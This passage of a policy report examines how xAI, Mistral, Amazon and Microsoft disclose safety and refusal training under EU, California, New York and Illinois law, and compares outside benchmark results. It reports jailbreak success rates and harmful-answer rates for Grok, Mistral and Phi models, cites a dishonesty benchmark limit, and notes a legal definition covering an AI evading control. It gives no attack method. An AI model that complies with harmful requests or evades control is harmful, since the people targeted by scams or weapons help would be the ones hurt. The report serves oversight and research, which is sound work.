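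The Act exempts developers from preparing documentation for regulators or customers if they release a model's weights under a free and open-source license and the model does not pose systemic risk. Small open models such as Ministral 3 probably qualify. The exemption makes sense for information that people can get from the weights, but people cannot learn from the weights how Mistral trained the model to refuse requests.

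It is harder to tell whether Mistral's larger models are above the systemic-risk threshold. On its governance page, Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk, but that label applies to models both above and below the threshold.

Companies that build products on a model are entitled to less information than regulators are. Annex XII covers the model's intended tasks, size, inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data, but not its training methods. A bank that builds a customer-service bot on Nova could therefore learn what kinds of data Amazon used without learning how Amazon trained the model to refuse to write scam emails.

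### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed all three. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

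The transparency chapter provides a standard form for the technical documentation, which covers the main stages of training and the reasons for key decisions. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of this information but does not require publication.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. The report covers how the developer trained the model, which principles the model should follow, which topics it should refuse and what safeguards the developer applied. The Code's examples of safeguards include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. A full report on a Nova or Mistral model would therefore include the refusal policy missing from the company's public documents.

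Signatories need to publish only a summary of the framework and the report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore know far more than the public about a developer's safety training, particularly Mistral's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025, including Amazon, Microsoft and xAI but not Mistral. As a signatory, Mistral has committed to writing a framework for the AI Office if one of its models poses systemic risk, even if the public never sees it.

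### The public summaries for Grok and Ministral 3

The Act does require one public document. As the blogger Maynard explains, Article 53(1)(d) requires developers to publish a summary of their training content on a standard template. The template has fields for the types and amounts of data, its sources, copyright and the removal of illegal content. It has no field for safety training, though developers could describe that training in an optional box at the end.

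xAI left that box empty in SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which it updated on August 12, 2026, to cover Grok 4.6 as well. xAI says it made Grok 4.6 from Grok 4.5 through "additional post-training and fine-tuning". It mentions safety mostly as a reason for filtering data. There is one exception, in the section on synthetic data, where xAI says it may use other models to generate training examples for purposes that include "instruction following, reasoning, coding, multimodal understanding, safety, and evaluation".

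That list is the closest the summary comes to describing safety training. It suggests that AI models wrote some of Grok's safety examples, but it doesn't show what the examples taught or how xAI used them. The summary reaches level 1 because it mentions post-training without linking a method to a safety aim.

Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers the smallest Ministral 3 model. Mistral also left the optional box empty and mentions safety only in connection with data filtering, which is not safety training. It says it used classifiers and other tools to find and remove illegal content from the training data.

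The summary covers the base, chat and reasoning versions together, so it can't show which data Mistral used in post-training. Mistral also lists the document's last update as July 31, 2025, which is odd because it gives December 2, 2025, as the day the model went on the market.

Even the answers about quantity are coarse. Maynard points out that Grok 4.5 and a model with three billion parameters both fall in the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens". Readers couldn't detect a few thousand safety examples in a total that large.

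The two forms confirm part of the list of signatories. In the copyright section, Mistral ticks "Yes" when asked whether it signed the Code, and xAI ticks "No". The question refers to the Code's copyright commitments, so xAI's answer is consistent with its having signed only the safety chapter.

### Who must comply with California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the law covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

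Amazon and Microsoft are far above the revenue threshold. The computing threshold is harder to check because developers often don't publish the figure. A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion active parameters, so its pretraining would have needed this much text to reach California's threshold:

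10^26 ÷ (6 × 35 billion) ≈ 480 trillion tokens

That is an implausible amount of training data for a model of its size. Reinforcement learning also counts toward the threshold, so the estimate is not conclusive. Still, SB 53 probably did not require Microsoft to publish any report on this model, even though its account of the model's safety training is the fullest it has published for a large model. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the computing power, which the same model would reach with about 48 trillion tokens.

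### What California requires

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the contents:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- its languages and types of output
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

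A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, any involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. A model card that contains all of this satisfies the requirement.

Neither list includes training methods. A developer whose framework includes safety training might mention it among the "other steps", and one sentence would probably be enough. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or an AI evading control. The law therefore does not cover training a model to refuse to write an ordinary scam email.

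Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. A developer that never writes about safety training has nothing to redact, so readers get no sign that information is missing.

California deliberately left much of this to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design suitable risk practices and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. One open question about applying the law is how detailed the frameworks should be. If officials demanded more detail, companies might disclose more about training, but the statute itself does not require that detail.

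### How the timing rule applies to Grok 4.5

xAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, and the model card is dated six days later. Between those dates, Forkast reported that xAI had released the model with no card or safety benchmarks. If SB 53 required a transparency report for Grok 4.5, xAI had to publish it by the time of release.

Some conditions for that duty seem to be met. Grok 4.5 was new, since xAI calls it the first release in its newest family of models. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Grok 4.5 was available in Cursor, which xAI had acquired, according to Axios. Cursor's customers would not count as testers just because xAI owns the tool.

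SpaceXAI does not say in the card's training section how much computing power it used, so the card does not establish that Grok 4.5 is above the threshold. xAI could also have published the required information elsewhere, since a transparency report does not have to be a model card. No authority is known to have ruled on the launch.

Under SB 53, xAI could have published a report on time without disclosing anything more about safety training. The card's one sentence on how xAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests already goes beyond the disclosures the law lists.

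### What xAI promises in its own framework

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. When xAI exceeded its own limit on dishonesty in 2025, its framework was still voluntary. Drew warned in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI should take heed of the new law.

xAI issued a new version on December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect, and stated in it that the framework complied with SB 53. It replaced that version on June 30, 2026, about a week before releasing Grok 4.5. The table compares what the two versions contain on training and related limits.

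| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Train and instruct models to decline requests with clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm | The same for "criminal or dual-use activity" |
| Hacking | Rely on the basic refusal policy | Train models to refuse requests for offensive hacking, including jailbreaks |
| Honesty | Train models to be honest and to obey an instruction hierarchy | Train against deception and sycophancy |
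| Dishonesty on MASK | Below 50% | No limit given |
| Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Below 1 in 20 | No limit given |
| SB 53 | States that the framework complies | Not mentioned |

Both versions commit xAI to some safety training, but neither describes a method. An official could ask for evidence that xAI had trained a model to decline harmful requests, but almost any relevant training would satisfy such a general promise. A numerical limit is much easier to enforce. The December version had two numerical limits, though it also allowed xAI to release a model despite a bad benchmark result if the expected benefits outweighed the risks. In June, xAI replaced both limits with a judgment based on risk tiers and all the available evidence, and added "as appropriate" to its list of safeguards.

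SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its framework. The June document contains no explanation of the changes, but xAI may have published one separately. The new version relies heavily on the terms of the EU Code's safety chapter, so xAI may have rewritten it mainly for European regulators.

The December document ends with a disclosure required by another California law, AB 2013, which concerns training data. This short disclosure covers eight models, from Grok 1 to Grok 4.1. It lists the same training methods as the Grok 4 card, again without connecting them to safety. The framework states the safety aim but gives no method for achieving it, so the two texts together still do not reach level 2.

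xAI has also sued to block AB 2013. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face", since it requires only high-level summaries. xAI argues that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A law that required details of safety training would probably face the same objections.

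### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California, New York uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires a transparency report before or at deployment, as explained in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only use or build on another developer's model are exempt. Fines for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

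The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) follows California's law closely and does not add a duty to describe safety training. That could change without a new statute, because the act has a section on rulemaking authority that officials may be able to use to ask for more detail.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework and audit duties start in 2028. In 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and follow new rules on whistleblowers. Before the governor signed the bill, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gave 2028 as the start for transparency reports too.

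Illinois requires nearly the same contents in the framework and the transparency report as California does. It also requires an audit, which Latham & Watkins (2026) calls an obligation "with no analog in California or New York law". The details below come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature.

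Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

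This could give an outsider a reason to examine safety training. Suppose a framework states that the developer trains its models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. To confirm this, an auditor might ask for the training examples, records of the training runs or the model's results before and after training. If the framework mentions only filters, the auditor would not have this reason to ask about training. The audit tests whether the developer did what it promised, not whether the training worked well.

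Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The copy must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers might at least learn whether the auditor looked at training records.

### Enforcement so far

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

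The best-known California cases concern OpenAI. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported this as a possible violation of SB 53. The allegation concerns risk assessments, not accounts of training.

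Later that month the attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents caused by its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The investigation is not a case under SB 53. Pho (2026) had already reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack.

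New York is preparing to enforce its law from the start. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026, and a separate state office has opened registration for large frontier developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). These developers must register by January 1.

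## Does saying little about safety training mean doing little of it?

Saying little about safety training sometimes means doing little of it, but it is weak evidence by itself. In the outside tests described below, Microsoft's Phi models gave fewer harmful answers than xAI's Grok models, and a Grok model did better than one from Mistral. Ranking the three companies by how full their fullest disclosures are gives the same order. But the comparison covers only a handful of models and includes no results for Amazon's Nova models or Microsoft's larger ones.

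### The inference from silence

Safety training costs money and reassures customers, so a company that had done a lot of it would probably want to describe it. A company that describes none may therefore have done little.

Silence is strong evidence of neglect only if careful developers are rarely silent. Suppose that half of all developers neglect safety training, and that 90% of those publish nothing useful about it. If 10% of careful developers are equally silent, a silent developer has a 90% chance of neglecting safety training. If 60% of careful developers are silent, the chance is 60%, not much higher than the 50% for a developer chosen at random.

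These numbers are invented, but real developers seem closer to the second case. Anthropic's September 2026 card describes post-training in one general sentence, although the company had the highest score in that summer's AI Safety Index. Amazon named two safety training methods for its first Nova models and none in the main text of its Nova 2 report a year later, but it probably had not stopped using them.

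### How Phi, Grok and Mistral models did in outside tests

Microsoft sells access to other companies' models, including xAI's Grok 4. In a catalog page last updated in September 2025, Microsoft warned customers that it had evaluated Grok 4 and found it "less aligned" than other models it had tested and offered. It reported a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and advised customers to add a safety system prompt and a content filter. Microsoft included no figures in the warning and did not name the other models. Microsoft competes with xAI, but it also had a commercial reason not to exaggerate the faults of a product it was selling.

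Two research papers from the same period do give figures, and both tested a Phi model and a Grok model. *SafetyFlow* (2025) used AI agents to build a safety benchmark automatically and ranked models by how often they gave harmful answers. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) sent reasoning models 20 harmful prompts in each of six categories, along with a set of jailbreaks.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, July 2026) tested Grok and Mistral models on 335 risks, using 2,680 prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. GPT-5.4-mini graded each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (October 2026) tested five small open models on 2,100 prompts each, many of them disguised with odd spellings or encodings.

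| Test | Model | Disclosure level for that model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafetyFlow* | Phi-4-mini | 2 | 5.2% harmful answers |
| *SafetyFlow* | Grok 4 | 1 | 25.3% harmful answers |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2 | 7.5% of harmful prompts and 2.1% of jailbreaks succeeded |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | Grok 3 mini | Probably 0 | 50.0% of harmful prompts and 76.0% of jailbreaks succeeded |
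| *AIR-BENCH Live* | Grok 4.3 | Not established | 0.72 out of 1 (higher is safer) |
| *AIR-BENCH Live* | Mistral Large | 0 or 1 | 0.17 out of 1 |
| *Quad-State Safety Evaluation* | Mistral 7B | 1 | 50.1% harmful answers |

Safeguards outside the model may have affected the Grok results, because outsiders use Grok through a service where xAI can add a policy reminder and block some requests. These safeguards would make Grok look safer, so they can't explain why it did worse than Phi, but they could explain part of its lead over Mistral Large. In the same test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores only because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model.

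Mistral 7B is the best example of a model whose developer said little about safety training and did little of it. Mistral's 2023 paper described a quick fine-tuning on public data and offered guardrails only through an optional system prompt. The model's 50.1% rate of harmful answers understates how readily it complied, because it failed to understand 40% of the prompts. Of its answers that were clearly harmful or clearly safe, 86% were harmful. The other four models, made by Google and Meta, gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 3.8% of all prompts.

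Mistral Large's score is harder to interpret. Mistral has used that name for several versions, and the test predates Large 4, for which Mistral reports a high refusal rate on hacking requests. Mistral may also have deliberately trained the model to refuse very little, because it sells customers the freedom to set their own rules.

Grok 4.3's results largely fit xAI's stated policy of refusing clear criminal intent and answering questions that are merely sensitive. The model scored 0.82 on fraud, the category for requests like the fake bank email, but only 0.25 on offensive language and 0.03 on erotic content. A permissive policy can't explain Grok's score of 0.50 on child sexual abuse, which was the lowest of the 14 models and below Mistral Large's 0.62.

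### Grades for models with moderation

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, shows how a filter can change such rankings. According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, the benchmark covers 12 hazards with more than 24,000 prompts. MLCommons publishes half of the prompts for practice and keeps the rest private for official tests. The grades compare each model with a reference built from two of the safest small open models. A model graded "Good" has 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and one graded "Very Good" has fewer than half as many.

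In French, MLCommons graded Mistral Large 24.11 "with output moderation" as Very Good and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini, without a filter, as Good. Mistral disclosed less about safety training than Microsoft but got the better grade, though the filter may be the reason. In English, however, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Microsoft's larger Phi 3.5 model as Very Good and Mistral's small Ministral 8B, again with moderation, as Good.

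An older version, Mistral Large 2402, also received a Very Good in English, and MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 1.0 En Us Official Default* lists it under a name that doesn't mention moderation. If MLCommons tested it without a filter, Mistral had a model that behaved quite safely despite publishing almost nothing about how it achieved this. But the prompts were easy to recognize as harmful. MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* calls them "clear cut" and warns that a good grade does not mean a model is safe.

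MLCommons gives Grok 3 no grade and lists it under "Opt Out", a heading for models whose developers prohibit benchmarking or asked the group to omit their results. Models from Nvidia and Tencent are on the same list. Customers lose a useful comparison when a developer opts out, but they can't infer from that what the grade would have been.

### Why a few cases can't settle the question

Three developers can be ranked in six ways, so a random order would match the order of disclosure one time in six. No test in the table includes all three developers, so the match also comes from separate tests of different models.

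Adding other companies makes the pattern less clear. *CAREBench* (2026) tested seven models on child-safety risks in June, running every prompt three times. OpenAI has generally written more about safety training than xAI, but its GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable answers to 58.0% of the prompts, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed on a little over half as many. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4, so results can differ greatly between models from the same company. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, at 2.3%.

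Models' safety rankings also depend on the choice of test. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) ranked models on nine fixed safety tests and again on newly written harmful prompts. The rankings had almost no correlation, with a Kendall's τ of −0.016 (1 means identical rankings, around 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed).

The rankings disagreed mainly because seven of the nine fixed tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the other two measured whether its output contains harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.67, meaning about five in six pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. Even good refusal tests would therefore disagree about some pairs, and the comparison of Phi, Grok and Mistral depends on only three pairs.

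### What a former xAI engineer alleges

Devin Kim worked at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025, first building systems to collect training data and later serving on its safety team. He sued xAI and SpaceX on June 9, 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. His law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, sets out the case in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026).

Kim alleges that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4. In July 2025, when xAI released the model, Kim proposed stronger tests for biological risks and said that xAI should train Grok to refuse dangerous questions. That month, Boaz Barak of OpenAI publicly asked whether xAI had done any safety training. Kim's account suggests that xAI did too little, not that it did none. The safety team was collecting data on catastrophic risks,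 and Kim was studying political and racial bias in Grok. According to the complaint, Ba fired Kim on September 15, shortly before a planned presentation to xAI's leaders, and most of the safety team later left.

Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented "Grok Code 1", presumably Grok Code Fast 1, in August 2025 to avoid tests required by EU law, and that Musk had to intervene. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 contains one of xAI's more detailed paragraphs on safety training. If Kim is right, xAI published that paragraph while one of its leaders was trying to avoid safety tests of the same model, so a fairly informative card is not proof of careful practice either.

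At a New York City Council hearing on October 16, 2026, Kim testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on safety training during his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. That is 1.5%, a very small share for a company building some of the most capable models. Three people could still produce a useful set of refusal examples, especially if other models wrote most of them.

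xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the lawsuit, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reported. At the hearing, a SpaceX government-affairs manager testified that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters that she did not believe this, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*.

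Kim has a financial interest in the outcome, since he is seeking damages, including lost pay and equity. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, could be an important witness. Kim says that Hendrycks objected to the dismissal during the meeting, and Hendrycks had publicly defended xAI's testing two months earlier. But Hendrycks is not independent of Kim, who became president of Hendrycks's organization, the Center for AI Safety, shortly before filing the suit.

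Kim's knowledge of the company also ends in September 2025. xAI published its fullest account of safety training seven months later, in the Grok 4.20 card. The company may have rebuilt the team by then, or a small team may have been enough to do what the card describes.

### Reasons for saying little

xAI and Mistral both treat details of training as trade secrets. xAI makes this argument in its lawsuit against California's training-data law, and Mistral has called its training logic proprietary. The concern is reasonable for an exact mix of data or a reward formula, because a model that refuses more precisely is also a more useful product. It is much weaker for a sentence that names a method and its purpose. Competitors can also learn about methods when employees change jobs. xAI has sued OpenAI over employees who left, and OpenAI (2025) denied in a court filing that it had improperly encouraged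 them to go. Whoever wins, those employees took what they knew with them.

Security is another reason for secrecy, and California's lawmakers allowed developers to withhold information that would endanger it. A list of attacks that still work would help people misuse a model. The danger is greatest for downloadable models, because the developer can't fix copies that people already have. But a company can publish its method and withhold the examples, much as MLCommons explains how its benchmark works but keeps half of the prompts private.

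Precise statements can also create legal problems. Drew warned xAI about California's new law after the company exceeded its own numerical limit on dishonesty. Kim said in his complaint that he believed xAI had misrepresented Grok to consumers as safe, so a company's lawyers might well prefer making no claim to making one that somebody can dispute. An accurate description of past training is less risky, because it doesn't promise that the model will always behave well. In their paper on Phi-3, Haider and colleagues described their training and reported an attack that worked in every language they tested.

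A staff shortage may explain some gaps. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight describes xAI as competing with the industry's largest companies "while maintaining a lean staff". That could account for a late card or a mistake in one, but a level 2 disclosure takes only a sentence, and xAI did explain in the Grok 4.6 card how it had trained the model for office work and computer-aided design. A staff shortage is a less plausible explanation for gaps at Amazon and Microsoft.

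Mistral directs customers to an archive of technical documentation, and European regulators can request more. Private disclosure can give people with a direct interest the information they need while keeping it from competitors. However, EU law does not entitle customers to a description of training methods, and someone who receives a scam email written by a model is usually not a customer of its developer. Outside researchers also can't check documents shared only with customers and regulators.

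Finally, a developer may think that a model behind the frontier needs less scrutiny. Haider and colleagues used similar reasoning to justify releasing Phi-3, and laws in Europe and the United States set stricter requirements for models trained with more computing power. The argument is good for biological weapons, which a weak model may do little to help build, but poor for fraud, because even a small model can write a convincing fake email from a bank.

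### What researchers lose

When developers don't publish their methods, researchers can't tell whether their own work is being used. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI know that xAI trained Grok 4.20 with something similar to their deliberative alignment, but they can't tell whether Grok 4.5 received the same training. Microsoft has disclosed that it used BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, for Phi-3, so anyone who found a serious error in the dataset could warn Microsoft and the people who run Phi-3. If Mistral had also used it without saying so, nobody outside the company would know to check its models.

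Missing information about training also makes test results less useful. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) calls it vital to publish the results of standardized safety tests, but such results rarely show why a model misbehaves. Mistral Large's score of 0.17 could mean that Mistral did little refusal training, in which case more refusal examples would help. Later training may instead have erased the refusals, and researchers would need a way to preserve them. Or Mistral may have deliberately left refusals to its customers, in which case better filters might do more good than any change to the model.
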